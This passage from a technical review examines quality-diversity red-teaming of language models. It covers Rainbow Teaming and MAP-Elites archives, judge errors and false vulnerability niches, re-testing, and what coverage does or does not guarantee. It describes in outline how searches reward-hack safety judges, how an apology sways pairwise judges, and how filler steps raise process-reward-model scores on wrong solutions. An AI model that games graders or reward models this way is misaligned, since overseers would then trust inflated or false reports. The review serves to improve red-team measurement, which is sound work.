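The advantage of hand-made axes is that people can act on the results. If an archive is full of successful authority attacks, a developer knows what to read and what to write training examples about. Mitra argues that a map of strategies and encodings is more useful to defenders than a single safety score. Hand-made axes also stay the same between runs, so a developer can search the same grid before and after fixing the model.

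The main weakness of predefined categories is that somebody has to foresee them. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed, predefined features as a limitation of Rainbow Teaming and suggest discovering categories automatically. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list makes the problem harder to notice. For example, QDRT's judge has to assign one of the eleven existing styles even to a prompt that uses a new trick, so the new attack looks like an unusual example of an existing style.

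Learned axes can separate attacks that nobody has named, but only if the difference shows up in the training data. A model trained on prompt texts will mostly learn how those texts vary, including in topic, length and tone. For example, Beutel and colleagues had to remove the goal from their embeddings before they could measure style. The axes also have no names, so somebody has to read the prompts in each region and guess what they share. If the axes change during the search, as in AURORA, a cell in one archive may have no counterpart in another.

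Wang and colleagues mention arranging categories in a hierarchy and training the descriptor on human feedback as compromises. A simpler one is to add an "other" category to a hand-made list. If many successful prompts fall into it, the list is incomplete. A tester could then group those prompts by similarity, read the groups and add new categories where they make sense.

Hand-made axes currently seem better for reporting results. Shelar and Desell's results show how much automatic groups can depend on a threshold or a choice of model, and this dependence is not visible in the scores. It matters less when the groups are used to find gaps in the list, because a person will read the groups before anyone relies on them.

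### Testing a descriptor

A tester can check whether the axes are independent by trying to predict a prompt's value on one axis from its values on the others. For two axes A and B, the usual measure is mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of prompts with value a on the first axis and value b on the second, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each value separately. The result is zero if the axes are independent and grows as one becomes easier to predict from the other. The calculation should use measured labels for all candidates, including rejected ones, because a full archive holds exactly one elite for every combination, so its labels always look independent.

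Assignment is repeatable if the same prompt gets the same cell each time. To test this, the tester can label a sample twice, change the order in which the judge sees the categories, or switch to another judge. If the descriptor uses responses, the target should also answer each prompt several times. Errors add up across axes, so if a judge repeats its label 90% of the time on each of two axes, and the errors are independent, it repeats the whole cell only 81% of the time.

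QDRT's QD-scores drop only slightly under a second style judge, which is reassuring about the totals. But a QD-score can stay nearly the same while many prompts move to different cells, so it is a poor substitute for comparing labels prompt by prompt. A developer who wants to know whether emotional manipulation works needs the individual labels to be right.

Two judges can also agree on a label that people would reject, so the labels need comparing with human ones. Raw agreement can flatter a judge if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

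κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If a judge and a person agree on 80% of prompts, but would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. For style labels, this work is largely still to do, and Wang and colleagues leave collecting human feedback on their style judges to future research. The sample should include elites from the final archive, because competition can concentrate the labelling errors there. A judge that looks accurate on ordinary candidates may be much less accurate on the prompts that survive.

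Finally, the difference between two cells should matter to a decision. MITRE's tactics probably meet this criterion, because defences against data theft differ from defences against malware that hides itself. Prompt length is more doubtful, because a developer would probably make the same repair for a model that fails on prompts of 300 characters as for one that fails on prompts of 400.

An axis that doesn't help the developer may still help the search, as the number of chosen points did in the example by Qian and colleagues. Prompt length might occasionally help in the same way. The tester could then keep length as an axis during the search and merge the length bins before reporting the results.

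## The quality score and its errors

Each cell keeps its highest-scoring prompt, so the search favors prompts whose responses the judge mistakenly scores too high, along with prompts that make the target model fail. Suppose twenty prompts compete for one cell and the target answers all of them harmlessly. The judge scores nineteen of the responses 0.1 but misreads the twentieth and scores it 0.8. The search keeps that prompt, and the cell counts as a vulnerability niche.

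Scoring a harmful response too low usually does less damage than scoring a harmless one too high. If the judge misses a harmful response, the search loses one prompt and may find a similar one later. A prompt that scores too high stays in the archive until a higher-scoring one replaces it. Until then, the search can use it as a parent, and its rewrites may keep whatever misled the judge.

Selection also inflates scores when the judge's errors are small. Suppose 24 candidates for a cell all deserve a score of 0.2, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 24 scores will then average about 0.39.

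### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a rule that searches each response for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The rule takes little compute and always gives the same response the same verdict, but it can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Mitra's rule of this type misclassified an estimated 12% of responses, mostly by counting ambiguous answers as refusals.

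As the mutator keeps rewriting prompts, it may also drift into a harmless request. The target answers it, and the rule records a success. Even test sets written for red-teaming contain such requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

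A classifier such as Llama Guard evaluates the content of the response, but its score is the probability of a violation, not a measure of severity, so a minor but obvious violation can score higher than a dangerous answer in indirect language. Classifiers can also misclassify unusual text. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one that flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker.

A scoring model is a language model instructed to grade harm on a scale, so that the search can distinguish partial from complete success. Munshi and colleagues used two, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score each response in ten harm categories, and took the highest category score as the quality score. A false alarm in any one category can therefore inflate the quality score. If a harmless response has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in each category, and these errors are independent, it has a 4.9% chance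 of at least one.

A pairwise judge only decides which of two responses is more harmful. If both are refusals, the judge still picks one, and its prompt is kept as the elite. The archive therefore needs a second judge to decide which elites count as successful attacks. Rainbow Teaming used GPT-4 and Llama Guard for this.

### Why Rainbow Teaming compares responses

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a pairwise judge. First, they cite earlier research in which language models agreed with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. They expect this difference to matter more in a search, because a search can end up exploiting the grader. Second, a numerical score has a maximum, so it can't distinguish between prompts that have reached it.

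Samvelyan and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when a candidate replaces the elite, with Llama 2-chat 7B as the target. In the first, the usual Llama 2 judge compared the two responses. In the second, the candidate replaced the elite whenever Llama Guard gave its response a higher probability of being unsafe. The second method had a higher attack success rate than the first according to Llama Guard, but a lower one according to GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the search raised the score without a matching increase in the harm it was supposed to measure. They also read the prompts the second method produced and found them worse.

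The version that used scores soon reached Llama Guard's maximum score and then replaced few elites, while the pairwise version kept replacing them even after it had filled the archive with successful prompts.

The GPT-4 result is good evidence that a search can overfit to its judge. It is weaker evidence that comparing attacks works better than scoring them, because the two versions also used different models as judges. A cleaner test would use the same model as the judge in both versions. The continuing replacements may mean that the attacks kept improving, but a judge that picked winners at random would also keep replacing elites.

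Pairwise judges have their own biases. They can favour whichever response comes first, so Rainbow Teaming shows its judge each pair in both orders. Tone can also sway them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, reports that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) shifted judges' preferences by up to 98% by adding an apology to the start of a response. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that deliberate attacks on judges worked on both single scores and comparisons, and that a judge's resistance depended heavily on its instructions and underlying model. A red-teaming search can unintentionally have a similar effect to these attacks because it selects for high scores.

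### Checks against people

Samvelyan and colleagues compared their two final judges with human labels on 100 prompts and responses. They drew the prompts at random from archives evolved against two sizes of Llama 2-chat, with and without the safety system prompt. Four of the researchers labelled them without knowing the mix or the success rates the automatic judges had reported.

| | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
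|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 83% | 58% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with people | 81% | 56% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard with people | 78% | 61% | 0.44 |

The last two columns are estimated from how often each judge called responses unsafe overall (70% for people, 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard). They show the differences between judges more clearly than raw agreement does. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, while Llama Guard agreed with people noticeably less.

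This check is stronger because its prompts came from finished archives, where selection has already concentrated the judge's errors. The search had also used a different judge, so neither GPT-4 nor Llama Guard was grading attacks selected using its own scores. However, the sample was small and all the labellers were authors of the paper.

The cybersecurity experiment lacked that separation. Its judge consisted of two models, Llama 2-chat 70B for a first analysis of the response and CodeLlama 34B for the final verdict of malicious or benign. The same procedure guided the search and measured its success:

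| Target | Successful by the automatic test | Successful by expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

A search that keeps whatever its judge accepts will tend towards a 100% success rate according to that judge, whether or not the judge is right. The experts disagreed most about the two targets that also served as the judge. These models may misjudge their own answers more often, but they are also the two larger models, and the experts reviewed only one run per target. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better automatic test.

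*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a much larger check, with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models, the newest from 2025, under several kinds of attack. Another judge, StrongREJECT, had scored all of these responses as harmful, but the human labelers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings both show that most responses were harmless.) Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

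The audit left out responses that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so it doesn't show that judges are this bad in general. But the search filters an archive in a similar way, by keeping what a judge has scored highly. Accuracy on the audit's filtered responses may be a better guide to an archive than the high agreement that judges reach on ordinary test sets. That accuracy must vary a lot, though, since people rated 70% of the responses from Rainbow Teaming's archives as unsafe.

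### Comparing models with the same judge

Using one judge for every target doesn't make the results comparable if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem in a formula. For a random sample of responses,

expected attack success rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of harmful responses. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

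Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first model, that model's measured rate of harmful responses is 60%. If the judge's rates on the second model are 0.76 and 0.16, that model's measured rate is 46%. The models look different only because the judge errs differently on them. They also describe a real case from earlier research, in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a type of safe answer from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, for harm. The two judges rarely made this mistake on other models.

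The formula can't correct an archive directly. A false positive rate measured on ordinary responses is too low for elites, because the search has had many chances to find responses the judge gets wrong.

### How repeated selection creates false niches

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of one request and succeeds if the judge flags any response. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed.

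MAP-Elites makes many tries per cell in the same way. Munshi and colleagues gave each search 15,000 queries for a grid of 625 cells. If the queries spread evenly, each cell gets 24 tries. Suppose the target has no real weakness anywhere, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a cell is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

and 0.71 × 625 gives about 440 vulnerability niches, all of them false. Someone who expected a 5% error rate to affect 5% of the cells would have predicted 31.

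Testing each elite once more, with a new response and a new verdict, would remove most of them. The judge would wrongly flag about 5% of the 440 a second time, which leaves 22. The re-test takes at most 625 queries, about 4% of the original budget. Lower error rates also produce false niches, though far fewer:

| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | False niches after the search | After one independent re-test |
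|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 | 22 |
| 1% | 134 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 0 |

The 5% is an assumption, not a measurement of the judges Munshi and colleagues used. Those judges evidently did much better than that on GPT-5-mini, since no score there exceeded 0.50.

This estimate also assumes that the search spreads its queries evenly over the grid. With Llama-3-8B as the target, the search filled only 394 cells. If all 15,000 queries had gone evenly to those cells, each would have had about 38 tries, and the same 5% error rate would produce about 340 false niches, which is fewer in total but 86% of the filled cells. A search that concentrates on part of the grid can therefore make almost every cell there look vulnerable.

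### When the judge repeats its mistakes

Independence is the assumption that matters most for the re-test. A judge that misreads a certain kind of response will probably misread it again. The result depends on how the 5% error arises:

| Source of the false alarms | False niches after the search | After a re-test with the same judge |
|---|---|---|
| A new chance at every evaluation | about 440 | 22 |
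| A fixed mistake for 5% of prompts | about 440 | about 440 |
| A fixed mistake for 5% of cells | 31 | 31 |

In the second case, each prompt either always misleads the judge or never does. The search draws 24 prompts per cell and keeps a misleading one if it finds it, and retesting that prompt gives the same result. In the third case, the judge errs only on certain combinations of risk and style. This produces fewer false niches, but they may form a pattern. For instance, if the judge mistook every hypothetical scenario for harm, the model would look vulnerable across a whole column of the archive, and a developer might spend weeks trying to fix it.

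Real errors are probably a mixture of these cases, and mutation can make them worse than any one case alone. A prompt that fools the judge can serve as a stepping stone just as well as a real attack can, because its descendants may keep the misleading feature and carry it into other cells.

Using a different judge for the re-test helps only if it doesn't repeat the first judge's mistakes. If it repeats half of them, about 220 of the 440 false niches remain. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' errors overlapped heavily. Three of them were right about 51% to 59% of the responses in a balanced set, but only 17% to 30% of those that every other judge got wrong. On some of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Mistakes in the human labels may explain some of this overlap, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. But the researchers'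 review of 90 outside labels found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful, so label errors are unlikely to explain most of it.

### Luck in the target's responses

Even with a perfect judge, a prompt's score would depend partly on chance, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Munshi and colleagues ran their target models at a moderately random setting (temperature 0.7), and their algorithm scores each candidate prompt once.

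If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The same calculation as for false alarms applies to prompts that rarely work. If every prompt in a cell works 5% of the time, 24 tries have a 71% chance of producing at least one harmful response. The search then stores the successful prompt with a high score, as if it worked every time. Unlike a false alarm, this is a real weakness, but the archive makes it look more reliable than it is.

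Counting the best of several responses has a similar effect. Under the best-of-four rule in Rainbow Teaming's transfer tests, a prompt that works 30% of the time has a 76% chance of counting as a success. Samvelyan and colleagues defend this rule because real users can also try again. The rule is reasonable, but its results aren't comparable with rates based on one response.

To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests mentioned earlier to Llama 2-chat 7B, 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any attack. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The study that published the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one response per request, but it used a different judge and settings, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. Still, 83% was higher than most of the elaborate attacks in that study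 had achieved against Llama 2.

### Re-testing elites and correcting the archive

Quality-diversity researchers encountered this problem in robotics, where sensor readings and starting positions vary between trials. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) treat both the quality score and the grid position as random quantities. The search should then look for solutions with a high average score rather than a single good trial.

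To measure how far an archive is from that aim, they test every elite again many times and place the elites in a new, empty grid according to the new results. This is the corrected archive. Earlier researchers had averaged 50 repeated tests per cell, whereas Flageat and Cully take the median of 512. They then calculate

QD-score loss = (original QD-score − corrected QD-score) / original QD-score

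The small archive from the first section has seven elites and a QD-score of 3.8. Suppose the tester runs each elite again several times, and their average scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The corrected QD-score is 3.0, which is 21% lower, and the number of vulnerability niches above 0.5 falls from four to two.

On four simulated robot tasks, ordinary MAP-Elites had the largest loss of all the methods compared. On three of the tasks, its loss was larger than that of a version that filled the grid with random solutions. Flageat and Cully attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing close variants of a good solution until one scores well by chance.

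They compared several remedies, giving each the same number of evaluations per round. The obvious remedy, testing every candidate several times and averaging the scores, did surprisingly poorly and found fewer kinds of solution on some tasks. They suspect that it discards promising but unreliable early solutions that later ones could have built on. The search also tests fewer candidates, because each one uses more of the evaluations.

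Archive-sampling tests each new candidate once but retests all the elites every round and updates their average scores. Each cell also keeps other good solutions in reserve, so one can take over when an elite that scored well by luck loses its place. This method and a close relative did best on the hardest of four test tasks. Deep-Grid, an older method, did best on the other three. It stores many solutions per cell and lets a new solution replace any of them, so the contents of a cell act as repeated tests of similar solutions. This relies on similar solutions getting similar scores, which may not hold for prompts, because a small change in wording can turn an answer into a refusal. More recently, *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) proposed a general way to build quality-diversity algorithms for noisy tasks.

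Researchers can report a corrected archive without changing the search. With 100 cells, running each elite 20 more times takes 2,000 target calls, a small addition to the tens of thousands of candidates in a Rainbow Teaming run. With 625 cells, it takes 12,500 calls, almost as many as the search by Munshi and colleagues used. Re-testing only the elites that count as successful attacks would take fewer calls.

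The median is a poor summary of a prompt's scores because it hides attacks that work less than half the time. If a prompt draws a clearly harmful response 40% of the time and a refusal otherwise, its median score is that of a refusal. The average score or the share of harmful responses would reflect the successful attempts. A tester also shouldn't delete an attack after one failed re-test, since a prompt that works 30% of the time will fail most re-tests.

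Repeated runs with the same judge correct for luck but not for the judge's consistent mistakes, so people also need to read some of the responses. The sample should come from the niches themselves, after the re-test. If people confirm 60 of 100 niches chosen at random, the tester can estimate that about 60% of all the niches are real, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. For an archive, this means also checking each risk category and attack style separately, because the overall rate could be 60% even if nearly every niche in one category or style is false.

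## What coverage shows about a model

The small archive from the first section has elites in seven of its nine cells, so its coverage is 78%. This figure is only the share of cells in which the search stored at least one prompt. It doesn't show what share of the model's weaknesses the tester has found, or what share of attacks the model is safe against.

### Three kinds of coverage

Shihab and Afrin separate three quantities that are easily confused:

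| Kind of coverage | A cell counts if |
|---|---|
| Visitation coverage | the search scored at least one valid candidate in it |
| Exploit coverage | its elite is a successful attack |
| Robustness coverage | after a repair, someone has shown that no attack in it exceeds a stated level of harm |

Visitation coverage is the ordinary coverage measure in MAP-Elites, because a default archive fills an empty cell with the first candidate that reaches it. It describes how much of the archive the search has reached. Exploit coverage describes the model because, if the judge was right, every cell it counts contains an attack that worked. Only robustness coverage supports a claim that the model is safe, and it is by far the hardest of the three to establish.

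Let g(c) be the harm done by the worst possible attack in cell c, whether or not anyone has found it. If the search finds an attack that scores 0.7, and the score is correct, g(c) is at least 0.7. It could be higher, because the search may have tried only a few dozen of the vast number of prompts that belong in the cell. The search therefore gives a lower bound on g(c), but showing that the model is safe in that cell requires an upper bound.

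Repairing the model doesn't automatically establish a proven limit. A developer may train it to refuse the attack stored in a cell while many other attacks in the same cell still work. Shihab and Afrin propose treating a cell as repaired only if a new search, started independently of the training attacks, stays below the stated level. Passing this test is still only evidence, because the new search can also miss attacks, and their theorems require a proven limit.

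### Full coverage without a successful attack

Suppose a second archive also has nine cells, and every elite in it scores 0.45:

| | Small archive | Second archive |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 78% | 100% |
| QD-score | 3.8 | 4.05 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Peak | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Exploit coverage (scores above 0.5) | 44% | 0% |

The second search had higher coverage and a higher QD-score, but a developer would probably worry more about the first model, which four kinds of attack can break. The second model may be giving vague, slightly harmful answers to everything. Whether that matters depends on the threshold for a successful attack. With a threshold of 0.4, the second archive would have nine successful attacks and the first would still have four.

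Visitation coverage and exploit coverage also differ in real archives. Munshi and colleagues' search covered 72% of the grid on GPT-5-mini without finding one vulnerability niche. In their comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, PAIR had higher visitation coverage than MAP-Elites but lower exploit coverage. PAIR filled 395 of the 625 cells (63%) and MAP-Elites filled 227 (36%), but only 73 cells scored above 0.5 for PAIR (12% of the grid), compared with 146 for MAP-Elites (23%).

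### Why a full archive may mean little

The archive would fill even if the model refused every prompt, because an empty cell accepts any first candidate, however weak. Rainbow Teaming prescribes the cell for each candidate. If it chose cells uniformly at random, it would need about 520 candidates on average to fill all 100, and a run has tens of thousands.

*Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) shows how much the admission rule can affect coverage, though with sounds instead of prompts. In its default algorithm, a new sound may enter every cell that is vacant or where it beats the elite, so the first sound fills the entire archive and coverage is 100% from the start. When each sound could enter only the cell for which a classifier was most confident, coverage reached about 57%. The QD-score followed a similar course under both rules, so the large difference in coverage came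 from how the researchers counted.

Coverage is more informative if a classifier decides which cell each finished prompt belongs in, because the mutator must then actually produce many kinds of prompts. Even then, coverage mostly measures the mutator. A method can also reach many cells without being good at finding strong solutions for them. In Mouret and Clune's retina experiment, random sampling had the second-best coverage, behind MAP-Elites but ahead of the conventional algorithm and novelty search with local competition.

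### What an empty cell means

If a model resists every attack of a given kind, a default archive still stores a failed prompt in that cell with a low score. Resistance is therefore the least likely explanation for an empty cell.

Under other rules, a cell can stay empty because the model resists the attacks. With RainbowPlus's score threshold, for example, a well-defended cell stays empty however often the search tries it. A cell can also stay empty when the descriptor depends on the response, because the classifier may assign a refused prompt to a different cell.

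A cell may be empty for at least three reasons other than the model's robustness. The mutator may be unable to write the required prompt, or may refuse to. The cell's combination of features may be impossible, as may be true of many of the 180 empty cells in Mitra's archive of 216. The search may also have run out of queries before reaching the cell.

A log of the search can help tell these cases apart. For each cell, the tester can record how many candidates the mutator aimed at it, how many landed there and how the target model responded. If the mutator never aimed a candidate at the cell, the search needs more queries. If it tried fifty times and nothing landed, a person or a different language model could try to write a prompt that fits the cell, to see whether the combination is possible. If fifty prompts landed and all failed, the tester knows only that the target model resisted those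 fifty.

Maps of results should also distinguish these cases. Shihab and Afrin warn that exploit coverage alone does not show whether the search examined a cell thoroughly without success. Samvelyan and colleagues used different colours for empty cells, unsuccessful attempts and successful questions in their archive of trivia questions.

Even a long record of failures supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose 24 independent prompts in a cell all fail. If a share p of the mutator's prompts for that cell would succeed, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)²⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 12%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 12% of such prompts work. This limit doesn't cover attackers who use tricks that the mutator never uses.

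### What a covered share can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove what follows when a developer has a valid upper bound for each repaired cell. Suppose the developer repairs seven of nine cells and proves that no attack in them can score above 0.1. For the other two, we know only that scores can't exceed 1.

At most two of the nine cells, or 22%, can then contain an attack scoring above 0.1. The average over all cells of each cell's worst attack is at most

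(7 × 0.1 + 2 × 1) / 9 = 0.30

In general, let ρ be the share of repaired cells, ε the proven limit for each of them, and u a limit on the harm in the remaining cells after the repair. Then

share of cells with an attack worse than ε ≤ 1 − ρ

average severity ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · u

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and u

The first line holds because only unrepaired cells can contain an attack worse than ε. The second adds the limits for the two groups of cells. The third holds because the worst attack must be in one of those groups.

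The limit u combines the worst harm in the unrepaired cells before training with the largest increase that the training caused there. It includes the increase because retraining a neural network can make it worse at something it used to handle well. A search can't establish either quantity with certainty, so a cautious tester sets u to 1.

The average gives every cell the same weight, but real attacks are not spread evenly. If 60% of them fell into the two unrepaired cells, the weighted average could be as high as 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64. Shihab and Afrin give a weighted version of the theorem for this reason. An attacker who can tell which cells are unrepaired will target them, so the average is a poor guide to the risk from such an attacker.

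### Why it can't limit the worst attack

The third line contains no ρ. Shihab and Afrin show that no general rule relates the share of cells repaired to the reduction in the worst remaining harm. Repairing 96% of the cells, for example, does not necessarily reduce that harm to about 4% of what it was.

Their proof uses a simple example. Suppose every cell contains an attack of maximum severity, and a developer repairs all but one of the cells perfectly and without side effects. With 100 cells, coverage is 99%, but the worst case hasn't improved because the last cell still contains an attack of maximum severity. The same example works with a million cells, so no coverage below 100% guarantees any reduction in worst-case severity.

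The proportional rule has some basis as an average over many possible repairs. If exactly one of 100 cells is dangerous and the developer repairs 96 at random, the chance of missing the dangerous one is 4%, so the expected worst harm is 4% of the original. In any single repair, though, the developer either fixes the dangerous cell or leaves its harm unchanged. The chance of missing at least one dangerous cell also rises with their number, reaching about 19% when there are five.

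Shihab and Afrin illustrated the point on an artificial grid of 576 cells, where they knew the severity of every cell. They built the grid from a few smooth peaks with some random variation and scaled it so that the worst cell had a severity of 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and then a simulated repair lowered the severity to 0.017 in every cell the search had reached.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst remaining severity | Proportional rule |
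|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search reached about 155 new cells, but the worst remaining severity didn't change. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells were still unreached, and one had 62% of the original maximum severity. Under the proportional rule, that figure would be 4%, or about 6% after adding the 0.017 that the repair leaves everywhere.

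The test used a single artificial landscape, and the repair was an edit to a table of numbers, so the test can't show how real training behaves or how large the gap usually is. The proof doesn't depend on the test, but the table shows that the proportional rule can fail badly on an ordinary-looking grid that wasn't constructed to make it fail.

### A bound based on distance

To limit the worst case, a tester needs some reason to believe that untested attacks resemble tested ones. Shihab and Afrin turn this into a theorem with three ingredients:

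- a distance d(a, b) between any two attacks
- a number L that limits how fast harm changes, so that the harm of a and b differs by at most L · d(a, b)
- a covering radius r, chosen so that every possible attack lies within r of one the tester has audited

If none of the audited attacks does more harm than ε after the repair, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

Every possible attack lies within r of an audited attack that does at most ε of harm. Harm can rise by at most L · r over that distance, so no attack can score above ε + L · r. With ε = 0.1, L = 0.5 and r = 0.4, that limit is 0.3.

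The number of covered cells doesn't appear in this formula. A thousand similar audited attacks leave r large, and a smaller set spread evenly over the possibilities can give a smaller r. If a measured score may be too low by up to ν, the bound becomes ε + ν + L · r, where ε is now the highest measured score.

### Whether L and r can be known for language

The simplest distance between two prompts is the number of tokens in which they differ. L is then at most 1, because harm lies between 0 and 1 and two different prompts differ in at least one token. But unless the tester audits every prompt, some prompt is at least one token away from all the audited ones, so r is at least 1. With L = 1, the formula gives an upper bound on harm of ε + 1 at best, which is uninformative because harm never exceeds 1.

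A useful result would require a much smaller L, meaning that changing one token never changes the model's behaviour much. GCG's attacks are fragile, which suggests that changing one token can sometimes change a real model's behaviour a lot.

A distance based on meaning does not solve the problem either. Misspelling a harmful request barely changes its meaning, and the attack works when the model answers the misspelled version after refusing the original. Two prompts can therefore be very close in meaning but differ greatly in harm, which makes L large. Testers could estimate L from pairs of prompts they have tried, but the steepest change they observe is only a lower bound on L.

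The radius r is just as difficult, because it depends on the most unusual attack anyone could write. If attacks can vary in ten independent ways, halving r also takes roughly 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as many audited attacks.

For chat models, nobody can currently put trustworthy numbers into the formula. It still helps describe what is missing when someone presents coverage as a safety guarantee. The bound may be more practical for a narrow system that accepts only a few measured inputs, because a tester can closely check their whole range.

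### A search on real reward models

Shihab and Afrin also ran MAP-Elites on process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Unlike chat models, these produce scores, which developers use to choose between solutions or to train other models. An attack succeeds if it edits a correct solution so that the final answer is wrong but the solution's score rises.

The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit (such as superfluous checking steps or a more authoritative tone) and five strengths. The search tried 45 edits on each of 107 school-level problems. It did this once scoring each solution by the average of its step scores, and once by its lowest step score.

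| Model | Successes with the average | Successes with the minimum | Exploit coverage with the average | Largest gain with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 44 | 1 | 40% | 0.294 |
| RLHFlow Llama-3.1 | 645 | 675 | 100% | 0.005 |

The two columns for Qwen differ because adding harmless-looking steps can raise an average but can never raise a minimum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.70. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 lifts the average to 0.825, while the minimum stays at 0.1. Rewriting the weakest step can still raise the minimum, so the minimum is not a complete defence. On a harder set of problems, it allowed 19 successes compared with 41 for the average, though the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

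In a control experiment, Shihab and Afrin replaced the deceptive edits with plain ones. All 47 successes came from the two edits that added neutral filler, and none came from the three that only corrupted the solution. The padding evidently caused the successes, whether or not it sounded persuasive. Several of the ten successful cells may therefore contain the same trick in different amounts, so an exploit coverage of 40% doesn't necessarily mean that the search found ten different weaknesses in Qwen.

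The threshold for counting a success determines whether the RLHFlow model or Qwen appears more vulnerable. Shihab and Afrin counted any increase in the score as a success. The search therefore succeeded in all 25 cells for the RLHFlow model, which makes it look far worse than Qwen by exploit coverage. But the largest increase for the RLHFlow model was 0.005, so its archive would have no successes if a success required a gain of more than 0.01. With that threshold, the share of problems with at least one success for Qwen would fall only from 16.8% to 15.0%.

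The archive for a third model, Skywork-o1, had no successes because the program meant to read the model's scores failed and returned zero every time. Shihab and Afrin excluded the result. In a published table, such a failure would look exactly like perfect robustness, so a tester should first check that the scores vary as expected on a few known examples.

MAP-Elites also covered this small grid less well than two other methods. With the same budget, random edits and a systematic pass through all the cells each reached an exploit coverage of 48%, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites and 12% for a single-objective search. With 45 tries per problem and only 25 cells, a search can try every cell. We can't infer from this result how the methods would compare on an archive of hundreds of cells.

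Shihab and Afrin applied the distance formula to the Qwen archive, defining distance by the kind and strength of an edit. They assumed a residual of 0.02 and set L to 0.46, the steepest change they had observed. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 audited cells, r stayed at 1 and the formula gave 0.48. The result dropped to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were audited and r became 0.

The 0.48 figure is higher than the largest gain the search had found before any repair, so it doesn't help a developer. The 0.02 figure is implausibly low because it uses a radius of 0. That radius means every cell contains an audited edit, but each cell also represents many other texts that nobody has checked. Shihab and Afrin say these numbers illustrate the formula and don't certify anything.

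### What software testing found about code coverage

Software engineers have argued for decades about a similar measure, code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during its tests. A test can't reveal a bug in a line that never runs, but running the line doesn't guarantee that the test will reveal the bug.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They introduced small artificial bugs and counted how many each set detected. Sets with higher coverage detected many more bugs, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95.

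But larger test sets cover more code and detect more bugs. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was only low to moderate. It fell to almost zero for one program and stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for another. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good.

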